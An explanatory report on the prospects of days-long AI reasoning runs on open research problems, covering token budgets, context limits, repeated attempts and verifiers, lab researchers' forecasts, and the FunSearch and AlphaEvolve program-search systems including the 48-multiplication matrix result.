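# Prospects for days-long AI reasoning runs on open research problems

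## What a days-long reasoning run is

A days-long reasoning run is a continuous effort, lasting a day or more of clock time, by an AI model or a group of models working together on a single problem. Laboratories have only recently been able to sustain such runs. *RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides by Noam Brown of OpenAI, traces the change there. OpenAI's o1 model worked on a question for seconds, the later o3 for minutes, and the model that reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. Present systems work for days or weeks. In 2026 laboratories ran such systems on famous unsolved problems, and several runs succeeded. It is harder to tell how much the extra time contributed, partly because "three days" can describe very different amounts of work.

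### Reasoning as written text

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that one token is about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. The model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. A model that must answer immediately can therefore do little reasoning first. If it writes down intermediate steps before answering, it can use each result in later steps. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought.

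Early users had to prompt models to reason step by step. Reasoning models do this by default because their developers trained them to. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) says that these models keep their "thinking" tokens separate from the answer, and that developers train them further by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, rewarded correct final answers without prescribing how the model should reach them. OpenAI's models do not show their reasoning tokens in the answer, but users pay for them as output.

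All of this writing uses inference compute, which is the computing power that goes into using a trained model rather than training it. A run's budget is the total inference compute its operators allow, measured in output tokens or dollars.

### Clock time, serial length and total tokens

The size of a run can be measured in three ways. Clock time is how long people wait. Serial length is the number of tokens in the longest single chain, where each step builds on the last. Total tokens is the number of tokens across all chains, which largely determines the cost. *Parallel-Probe* (2026), a paper on making parallel reasoning cheaper, reports serial length and total tokens separately because two methods can cost the same but take very different amounts of time.

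Output speed determines how much clock time a given serial length takes. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, a comparison of two leading models of 2026, lists speeds of 66 and 75 tokens a second. At about 70 tokens a second, a single uninterrupted chain would produce about 6 million tokens a day, or 4.5 million words. The table shows how much one day's run can differ from another at that speed.

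| Shape of the run | Clock time | Longest chain (tokens) | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unbroken chain | 24 hours | 6 million | 6 million |
| 1,000 unbroken chains side by side | 24 hours | 6 million | 6 billion |
| 1,000 chains side by side, with fresh starts every hour | 24 hours | 250,000 | 6 billion |

The last two runs cost the same, but no line of thought in the last one lasts longer than an hour. Real runs can have far more lines of thought running in parallel. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an 88-hour effort that used about 130 billion output tokens. A single chain writing 70 tokens a second would need almost 60 years to produce that many. Clock time also includes periods when a model writes nothing, such as when it is waiting for a program to finish.

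### Why one chain cannot simply go on

The nearest limit is the context window, which is all the text a model can refer to while it writes, including its own output. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of its Claude documentation, gives a window of one million tokens for its current models and a maximum of 128,000 output tokens per request. At 70 tokens a second, a model reaches the request limit in half an hour and fills the window in about four hours. Accuracy and recall fall even before the window is full, and they get worse as it fills, which Anthropic calls context rot.

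Longer chains also take more computation. With full attention, in which a model relates each token to every earlier one, computation grows with the square of the length, so a chain twice as long takes about four times as much. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that one training step took about four hours on 256 graphics processors when responses averaged 100,000 tokens. Chains usually continue past the window through compaction, in which software replaces the earlier text with a summary the model has written. The model loses whatever the summary leaves out, unless it saved a copy elsewhere.

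Mistakes can also limit the length of a run. If each step is right with probability *q* and errors are never corrected, the chance that *t* steps in a row are all right is *q*^*t*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives from this the length of task a model can finish half the time, which is ln(0.5)/ln(*q*). That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. Under these assumptions, long runs need very high accuracy per step, but a small gain in accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish.

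Sinha and colleagues tested this on a deliberately simple task. They gave models a table of words with a number for each, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total. Models that answered without written reasoning were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best of them in the main test fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, partly because earlier errors made later ones more likely. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors rose, even in larger models. Reasoning models stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong, and GPT-5, then new, could add more than 2,100 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy.

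That result removes one objection to long runs, though only for a task where every step is obvious and the plan is provided. Research produces intermediate results that later steps use without rechecking. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a missing filter or a wrong identifier early in a data task stays in the working material, so the final output is internally consistent but wrong. The equivalent in mathematics is a false lemma that the next fifty pages depend on.

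The rate at which real performance falls with task length is less clear than the formula suggests. Across the ten models in *Beyond pass@1* (2026), mean success was 76% on short tasks, 60% on medium ones, and about 51% on both long and very long ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats compounding error only as a useful starting assumption. It cites Vending-Bench, a test in which models manage a simulated vending-machine business over runs of more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear link to a full context window. If long runs tend to go either well or very badly, there is a case for starting several.

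### Serial and parallel work

Parallel chains avoid most of these limits, since each can stay short. Noam Brown's slides describe parallel methods as faster but less efficient with computing power, because the chains cannot build on one another. Experiments comparing parallel chains with longer single chains have had mixed results, seemingly because the tasks differed. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), several parallel chains beat two ways of extending a single chain, by about 22% and 47% in accuracy, within the same budget of 16,000 tokens. On the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, where each step depends on the previous one, a majority vote among parallel answers barely helped. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) found neither approach consistently better on programming problems. All three used far smaller budgets than a days-long run would.

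McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) come closer in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. At the UK AI Security Institute, they gave models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, counting both input and output, on five sets of hard tasks. Scores on advanced mathematics kept rising well past the usual budget of one million tokens, although that set had only 12 problems. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. Parallel attempts helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks where a model works step by step in a persistent environment, such as a codebase.

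### Agents and scaffolds

Days-long runs usually mix the two kinds of work, and ordinary software coordinates them. An agent is a model that works in steps and can use tools such as code, search and messages. The scaffold is the software around the model. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes it as standing between the model and its surroundings and giving structure to the model's planning. In a long run, the scaffold may divide a problem into parts and give each part to a subagent, which starts with an empty context window. The subagent might work for an hour and return a page of results, which the scaffold stores and passes to whichever agent needs it next. No single chain of reasoning grows very long, but the work as a whole can continue for days, provided that the stored notes stay consistent with one another.

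*The Horizon Gap* argues that success on long tasks depends less and less on the model and more on this surrounding software. Part of its evidence is a count of papers, which is a better measure of where researchers have put their effort than of what made systems succeed. The survey also notes that researchers have done more to add agents than to improve individual agents' ability to correct themselves.

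### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The simplest way to spend a large budget is to try the same problem many times. Let *p* be the success rate per attempt, the chance that one independent attempt by a given model solves a given problem. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

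If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.001, 100 attempts have a 9.5% chance of at least one success, 1,000 have a 63% chance, and 3,000 have a 95% chance. For small *p*, a 50% chance takes about 0.7/*p* attempts and a 95% chance takes about 3/*p*, so a model with twice the success rate needs half as many attempts. At a million tokens each, 3,000 attempts use 3 billion tokens. Running them in parallel takes about four hours, compared with more than a year if they run one after another.

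In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked the formula against records of models attempting 128 mathematics problems thousands of times. The formula held for each problem, but the average over all the problems improved much more slowly because a few had tiny values of *p* and stayed unsolved through very many attempts. Famous open problems presumably have tiny values too, though nobody knows *p* for any of them in advance. After 3,000 failed attempts, however, a value much above 0.001 is unlikely.

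The formula assumes that attempts are independent, as separate attempts from the same prompt are. For agents that exchange messages, it is only a point of comparison, because an insight or mistake that one agent shares can help or mislead all the others.

It also needs *p* to be above zero, and in practice well above. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave small models 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models solved none, even with 10,000 attempts. A model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually write the right answer, but this may take more attempts than any budget allows.

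Finally, a run needs a verifier, which is any procedure that can recognise the right answer among thousands of wrong ones, such as a proof checker, a test program or an experiment. On a set of mathematics word problems, Brown and colleagues found that extra attempts helped little without a reliable verifier. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among the attempts rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. When the researchers had to pick one answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the largest improvement in the share answered correctly over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

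More attempts make up for a verifier that sometimes rejects right answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that they don't make up for one that accepts wrong answers. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is right (*p* = 0.001) and one wrong attempt in a hundred passes the check. A thousand attempts then yield, on average, one right answer and ten wrong ones that look equally good, and making more attempts doesn't change that ratio.

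### Lean

Lean is the strictest verifier in wide use for mathematics. It is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Mathematicians write the definitions, the theorem and the argument as code, often drawing on Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics. A core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if it follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and stated axioms. Gaps can be marked with the word "sorry", and a simple command shows whether a theorem depends on one. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, explains that Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what people think it means, so a person still has to read the statement and its definitions. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to cheat. For these it recommends a tool that compares the theorem with a trusted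 copy and checks the proof with several independently written kernels. Lean is attractive for long runs because people can trust a very long proof after reading a small part of it.

### Open problems and benchmark questions

An open research problem has no known solution, whereas the author of a benchmark question normally knows the answer, so the question is certainly solvable and easy to score. The research group Epoch AI tracks a collection of open problems alongside its ordinary benchmarks. Its *About FrontierMath* requires that serious attempts at each problem have failed. Even in the lowest of four tiers, "moderately interesting", a problem must be at least ten years old and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. For an early set, the mathematicians who proposed problems guessed how long the most capable person would need, working full time, to have an even chance of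 success. Their guesses, given in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

Epoch AI can check solutions that nobody has yet seen because its problems ask for a specific object or algorithm that is hard to find but easy to test. This format excludes many important questions whose answer would be a proof. Some of the problems may have no solution of the kind requested, in which case *p* is exactly zero. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this is true of at least 10% of the problems and probably fewer than 40%. Its standard test gives each AI system four attempts per problem, with a million output tokens per attempt. That total is less than one unbroken chain would write in a day.

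## What lab researchers said longer thinking would achieve

OpenAI researchers were proposing far larger budgets than that from the day the company released its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. Noam Brown wrote that day that o1 thought for seconds, and that OpenAI wanted later versions to think for hours, days and even weeks. Such answers would cost more, so Brown asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug, breakthrough batteries or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI models working under human guidance proved the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers, in November 2026.

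In his 2026 lecture slides, Brown asks nearly the same question and explains the economics behind it. The cost of training models had grown quickly, while a ChatGPT query without reasoning still cost less than a penny. A drug or a famous proof is worth far more, so there was a lot of room to spend more on each answer.

Brown's evidence that the spending would be worthwhile came first from games. Claudico, a poker program Brown helped build at Carnegie Mellon University, lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands in 2015. Its successor, which relied far more on planning during play, beat professionals in 2017. The slides also cite the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which was superhuman when it could search ahead before each move but not when it had to move at once. However, games have fixed rules and a definite winner, which give a program an exact goal to search for, and there is no comparable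 way to score a half-finished proof or an idea for a drug.

In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a podcast interview from mid-2025, Brown added that a model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps. He said a pigeon would play no better chess after a thousand years of thought, and GPT-2, an early language model, would have gained almost nothing from reasoning. OpenAI's models were then working for about 15 minutes at a time. Brown expected this to grow to hours, days and weeks, and said that models were also getting more done with the same amount of computing.

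### The Olympiad and a ten-hour programming contest

In July 2025 OpenAI tested an experimental model on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), the model worked for two sessions of 4.5 hours, the same time contestants had, without the internet or other tools. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Of the 630 contestants, 26 did better. A Google DeepMind system got the same score as OpenAI's model.

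Sheryl Hsu, one of the three researchers in OpenAI's core team, said the team raised the model's thinking time from minutes to hours late in the project, and that this gave "surprising gains" on an internal test. OpenAI did not publish scores for each length of time. The 4.5 hours also understate the work involved. Brown said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview with the team, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, that they had also scaled up parallel computing, using several agents, but he gave few details. The model used a lot of computing power on the sixth problem and returned no answer.

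The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former medallists graded each proof and agreed on every grade. The team could have used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but wanted methods that would also work on tasks with no exact checker.

Another OpenAI model had just come second in the Heuristics World Finals of AtCoder, a programming-contest site, after writing code for almost ten hours. These contests set optimisation problems for which nobody expects a perfect answer. A contestant can run a program, see how well it does and improve it, so there is an obvious way for longer work to produce a better result. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the same reinforcement learning system helped to train both models, and that OpenAI named sessions of several days as its next step. It also lists questions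 from the AI critic Gary Marcus that OpenAI had not answered, including how much each Olympiad problem had cost.

### An automated researcher by March 2028

In the August 2025 OpenAI podcast *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, connected long runs to the larger aim of a big computer producing ideas that "fundamentally change our understanding of the world", which Pachocki thought was not far away. Pachocki's economic argument, a little different from Brown's, was that a result can be useful to many people, so it may justify far more computing power than any one user would buy. Pachocki said this had barely begun to happen but soon would. Szymon Sidor, an OpenAI researcher on the same podcast, argued that a model with superior mathematical reasoning should disrupt any field that people can model mathematically. The Decoder's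 report on the conversation, *OpenAI aims to build AI systems that can work on problems*, describes planned systems that would work for hours or even days and run experiments as well as reason.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes his second goal as "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman added that OpenAI might fail completely.

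Pachocki later explained the two terms. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), an intern is a system that can take on tasks that would take a person a few days. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, an April 2026 interview, he said a full researcher can work alone for longer and from vaguer instructions. Someone could just tell it to improve the next model, whereas an intern needs a specific technical idea. He thought models that could work alone for a couple of days were not very far off.

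OpenAI's definition of an intern counts the time a person would need for the work, and a model might do a few days of human work in an hour. Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, used a similar measure. According to The Decoder, he said that models had gone in two years from simulating minutes of a student's thinking to simulating days or even a week, and that weeks and months would come next. A system could meet either measure without running for a day.

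On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern and kept March 2028 as the target date for a full researcher. By then the agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this more than three days of research output, but the figure measures how long agents ran, not what they produced. OpenAI's data on results are more modest, showing that over the previous six months people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and published the result.

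Comparable statements from OpenAI's rivals focused more on the problems than on how long models would think. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in mid-2025 that the hardest part was coming up with interesting problems, according to the host of the Sequoia Capital interview. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had told an unreleased version of its Claude model to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". Claude failed but improved a related result.

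### Three separate claims

Brown's 2024 post claimed, without separating the three ideas, that models will work for days, that their results will keep improving as they do, and that those results will include new science. Some of these claims could be true without the others. A model might work for a week but make no progress after the first hour. It might improve steadily without producing anything specialists didn't already know. A twenty-minute run might also produce a new theorem.

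| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models can keep working for days | Records of runs in which late steps use early results and correct early mistakes, with no person stepping in | Runs that loop, lose earlier results or need frequent help |
| Results improve as they work | Tests of one model on the same problems at several budgets, with success still rising at the largest and ahead of separate short attempts at equal cost | Success that levels off after a few hours, or that short attempts match |
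| The results include new science | A checked answer to a question that specialists had tried and failed to settle, or a drug that works in trials | Repeated failure of large runs on such questions, or "new" answers that turn out to be in the literature |

By June 2026, Brown was confident that models could keep working for long periods. In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Brown said that with a reasonable scaffold, the newest models could think for weeks on some benchmarks before their scores levelled off. Users of a new command that gives a model a standing goal had already started tasks that took more than a week. Brown had not personally left a model alone for weeks, and doubted that one left alone that long could yet write a complete poker program.

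Whether longer thinking improves results depends on the task. Brown gave examples of two extremes, and most tasks fall between them. Someone who does not know when Abraham Lincoln was born, and cannot look it up, will do no better after a week of thought than after five seconds. Someone guessing at random will eventually solve a Sudoku puzzle, because they can check each filled grid against the rules.

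The best early evidence that longer thinking helps on an open problem came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that a square grid was close to the best arrangement. According to *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, an OpenAI podcast with three of its researchers, the model's accuracy on this problem rose with thinking time and reached almost 50%. That is a large effect, but it comes from a single problem, which drew attention because the model had solved it.

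The same case supports the claim about new science more strongly than the claim about days-long runs. OpenAI said it was the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield of mathematics. Brown told No Priors that the budget had been "dirt cheap". Other people then got GPT-5.5, a public model, to produce the disproof by asking it for a list of strategies and steering it towards a promising one. Brown guessed that a general scaffold could have done this without the steering, for between $1,000 and $100,000, by having the model investigate every strategy on its list. Most of that budget would go towards trying different strategies, and no single line of work would need to last for days.

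When a run on a famous problem fails, its operators can always say that it needed a larger budget or a better model, so no single failure refutes the claim that longer thinking will produce new science. OpenAI is easier to hold to its prediction of an automated researcher by March 2028 because that prediction has a date, although the company will presumably also decide what counts as an automated researcher.

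### A month-long test takes a month

Brown also told Sequoia Capital in 2025 that if a model thinks for 1,500 hours (about nine weeks), testing it takes just as long. By mid-2026 OpenAI was releasing a new model every two or three months, so a test of that length would end at about the time a successor appeared. Brown concluded that nobody knew the limits of what any current model could do, because nobody had run one for long enough.

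More processors would help only partly, because researchers can run some experiments side by side but often need the result of one before they can choose the next. Ten rounds of three-week experiments take seven months however many machines are available. In the Latent Space interview, Brown called this the strongest case for "long timelines", the view that very capable AI is still far off. A year later he gave the same reason for doubting that AI would improve itself overnight. Drug research has a further delay that longer thinking can't shorten, since testing whether a drug extends life means waiting to see how long people live.

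Cost is a problem too, because an accurate benchmark score can require dozens of queries on each of hundreds of problems. At $1 million a query, 30 queries on each of 200 problems would cost $6 billion. The newsletter Signal to Noise quotes Brown's February 2026 estimate that measuring a model at that budget might cost billions of dollars per release.

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Brown proposed that developers publish curves of performance against computing power instead of single scores. They could then measure a model up to a budget they can afford and project its performance beyond that. Brown told No Priors that the UK AI Security Institute had found models still improving at 100 million tokens, along a visible trend and without sudden jumps. Brown said little research had been done on how well such projections work. They would also miss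 faults that appear only late in a run, such as the loops that trapped models in the vending-machine test. Brown's slides put a typical safety budget for testing dangerous capabilities at under $100, and note that a government could easily spend $10 million.

The prospect of better models was also a reason not to attempt long runs. Brown guessed that the cost of disproving the unit distance conjecture fell by a factor of 10 or 100 with each new model. OpenAI was therefore encouraging its mathematicians and physicists to concentrate on building better models rather than spend all their time pushing current ones to their limits on open problems. The scarcity of very long runs before mid-2026 is thus only weak evidence that such runs would have failed.

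### Contest problems and research problems

Sceptics mostly doubted that success on set problems would carry over to research. The mathematician Terence Tao tried o1 when it came out and found that it could reach a correct solution with a lot of hints but did not produce the key ideas itself. He compared it to a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" (quoted in Willison, 2024). In June 2025 Tao thought that Olympiad problems were too hard for AI to solve in real time, and prediction markets put AI's chance of a gold medal that year below 20%. The medal-standard result came the next month.

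The Olympiad team was cautious about what the result meant. Alexander Wei, who led the work, compared problems by how long they take people. A strong student needs a few seconds for a grade-school problem and 90 minutes for an Olympiad problem, while a research breakthrough takes a year of work, or about 1,500 hours. Wei called this last thousandfold gap "very intimidating". By the same figures, models had just progressed from problems that take seconds to problems that take 90 minutes, an increase at least as large, in about two years. Wei thought the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, were still "very far away", but that forecast lasted little more than a year.

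Research problems differ from contest problems in more than length. A contest problem, like a benchmark question, is chosen by someone else and is known to have a fairly short solution. Pachocki pointed out in April 2026 that even when a year-long problem has a perfectly clear goal, what to do on the first day is an open question, so a model has to learn to judge partial progress. Wei noticed a related weakness in the Olympiad model, which did well on problems that break into many small steps but worse on combinatorics problems that require a leap of insight, including the sixth problem, which it didn't solve. Other sciences also involve experiments, which are part of even the school-level Physics Olympiad.

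In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt put current models at about the level of a contest problem. The newsletter writer Alberto (2026) considers that view obsolete by May, when the unit distance result appeared. Sceptics then focused on the kind of research involved. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* argued that the model had combined existing ideas from several subfields without inventing a new technique, and that people could still think more deeply about any one problem. OpenAI's researchers largely agreed. One said on the podcast about the result that settling P versus NP, the central open question of theoretical computer science, might take a new theory and many books of new ideas, and that AI seemed unable to build such theories yet.

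Brown had run into the same limit with poker. Recent models made the algorithms from Brown's doctoral research about a thousand times faster, but when Brown asked them for an algorithm better than any published, they could not produce one, even with a lot of time. Brown attributed this to the models' poor research taste, meaning they were bad at telling which directions are worth pursuing, and said that their taste was improving with each release. In August 2026, after OpenAI announced ten new results from its Astra model, Brown wrote that Astra was not creating new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures, and that OpenAI had tried it on other major problems without success so far.

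## Algorithm search with an automatic scorer: FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and matrix multiplication

Before reasoning models existed, Google DeepMind had found another way to apply a large computing budget to open problems. Its FunSearch system, published in December 2023, used a language model to write short pieces of code without long reasoning. An ordinary program scored each piece, and the system returned the best ones to the model to improve. A search could include a million of these short attempts, so its size did not depend on how long the model could reason.

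### The search loop

Suppose a mathematician wants to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating any triangles or four-sided loops. The traditional approach is hill climbing. A program starts with a random arrangement, adds or removes a line, and keeps the change if the result scores better. FunSearch and its successors do something similar, but they change programs that produce arrangements instead of the arrangements themselves. The loop works like this:

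1. A person writes a scoring program, which takes a candidate and returns a number. Here it might count the lines and subtract a penalty for each forbidden loop. The person also supplies a simple starting program.
2. The software picks a few of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model writes a new version.
4. The software runs the new program and scores the result. It throws away programs that crash, run too long or produce something invalid.
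5. The software stores the rest in a database and goes back to step 2.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain why it helps to search among programs. Many of the best mathematical objects, including the best answer to the 50-point problem, can be described by short programs, while most mediocre ones cannot. Asking a model for a new program takes far more computation than adding a line to a drawing, but the search may need thousands or millions of times fewer candidates.

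Attempts in this loop can build on earlier ones, unlike independent attempts, which all have the same chance of success. However, the whole search can settle on one mediocre idea. To reduce this risk, FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs. It periodically discards the worse half of these populations and restarts each one from one of the best programs in the remaining populations.

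### FunSearch and the cap set problem

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) tested FunSearch on the cap set problem. The problem asks for the largest number of points one can choose from an *n*-dimensional grid, where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, with no three in a line (lines wrap around at the edges). Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are around 3^1,600 possibilities, far too many to check one by one.

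The researchers wrote most of the program, which started with an empty set and kept adding the allowed point with the highest priority. The model wrote only the function that assigned priorities, starting from one that treated all points alike. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. The searches used about a million samples from Codey, a model trained to write code, typically with 15 machines generating programs and 150 processors scoring them. For some problems, the researchers ran several searches and reported the best result.

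FunSearch also improved a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with the number of dimensions, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. This was a small step, since the known upper bound was 2.756. But the researchers read the winning program, noticed that it treated groups of coordinates symmetrically, and used that symmetry to improve the bound further.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses the same loop with stronger models and larger programs. FunSearch changed a single function of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can change whole files with hundreds of lines. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) paired a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced many ideas, with the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro, which produced fewer but better ones. They report that thousands of samples were enough where FunSearch had used millions. With fewer candidates to score,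 the system could use up to 100 hours of computing on each one.

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) calls this drop in the number of samples remarkable and says it would be good to understand its cause. Better models probably explain part of the drop, since AlphaEvolve's results improved with stronger models, whereas FunSearch had gained nothing from larger ones.

For most of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for an object. Each program received the best object so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to find a better one. One slow request to the language model could therefore produce a program that quickly searched millions of candidates. The final record often came from a series of programs, in which early ones made large gains and later ones made fine adjustments. This work is serial, but each step passes on a saved object and its score,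 so an error in the model's reasoning cannot build up as it can in a long written argument.

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them, beat it on about 20% and fell short on the rest. Many of the matched results were probably already the best possible. The improvements were often small. In the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, AlphaEvolve raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. The true maximum is unknown, but mathematicians have proved that it is at most 868. Davis doubted that such results mattered much to mathematicians and criticised Google for describing only the problems where AlphaEvolve had set a record. Davis also asked how much human time, how many attempts and how much computing the results had taken.

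In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues, including Terence Tao, reported the successes and failures of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several, but in others it did not reach results already in the literature.

They also measured how the number of parallel threads affected the search on one of the easier problems, a question about how small the peak of a certain kind of average can be. Searches with 20 threads beat the published record much sooner than searches with two, but they cost more because they made more requests to the model in total. A second test compared an expensive model with one that cost between a fifteenth and a thirtieth as much per token. The cheap model needed about twice as many requests, but running it many times was still the cheapest way to beat the record, at a total of a few dollars. On a harder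 problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

### How much people contributed

AlphaEvolve can run without help, but people make important choices beforehand. Georgiev and colleagues say that they usually set up a problem in no more than a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules led to valid solutions. The two accounts are compatible, since Georgiev and colleagues had become better at using AlphaEvolve with practice. Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

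In one of their experiments, a small hint was enough to improve AlphaEvolve's results substantially. The task was to find a small Nikodym set, a set of points that satisfies a condition about lines, in a *q*-by-*q* grid, where *q* is the square of a prime number. With no hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about *q* log *q* of the *q*² points. The researchers then told it that a set leaving out about *q*^(3/2) points was possible, without explaining how to build one, and it immediately found sets of roughly that quality. For *q* near 10,000, ignoring constant factors, this raises the number of points left out from about a hundred thousand to a million. Nobody could give such a hint with confidence for a problem that is truly open.

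In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve built Nikodym sets from complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse. The researchers simplified the idea by hand and got a better construction, which became the basis of a separate paper by Tao. A related problem concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions, Google's Deep Think model proved that it worked, and another AI system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. The proof in four dimensions was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it themselves.

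Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had found because of the time and effort involved. They thought it was probably unsuited to problems that need a deep new insight.

### From 49 multiplications to 48

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is about multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The ordinary method uses *n*³ multiplications of single numbers to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices. For 2-by-2 matrices this is eight, because each of the four entries in the answer is a sum of two products.

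In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Two of his products are (*A*₂₁ + *A*₂₂)*B*₁₁ and *A*₂₂(*B*₂₁ − *B*₁₁). Their sum is *A*₂₁*B*₁₁ + *A*₂₂*B*₂₁, which is the lower-left entry of the answer. Each product also contributes to another entry, and this kind of sharing saves one multiplication overall.

The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A 4-by-4 matrix can be cut into four 2-by-2 blocks, and Strassen's method works on blocks just as it does on numbers. It needs seven block products of seven multiplications each, or 49 instead of 64. Each further doubling multiplies the count by seven, so multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices with *n* = 2^*k* takes 7^*k* = *n*^(log₂ 7) multiplications. The exponent is just below 2.808 (Chan, 2020, *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication*). The additions do not change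 it. In general, if a scheme of this kind multiplies *m*-by-*m* matrices with *r* multiplications, its exponent is log_*m*(*r*).

AlphaEvolve found a scheme for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers that takes 48 multiplications. It can be applied recursively to larger matrices, with an exponent of log₄ 48, or about 2.792. For 56 years, nobody had found a recursive scheme for 4-by-4 matrices of real or complex numbers that took fewer than the 49 multiplications of Strassen's. With ten levels of recursion, on matrices with about a million rows, the new scheme needs about 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

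AlphaEvolve started from a standard optimisation program that looks for multiplication schemes by gradual numerical adjustment. The scorer ran each new version on several matrix sizes from many random starts, and recorded the fewest multiplications the program reached and how often it did so. AlphaEvolve improved the program through 15 successive changes, which included adding random noise and rewarding solutions made of whole and half numbers. The scorer rounded each solution to whole and half numbers so that a scheme that was only approximately right could not pass. AlphaEvolve set records for 14 matrix sizes, but for 3-by-3 matrices it only matched the best known count of 23 multiplications.

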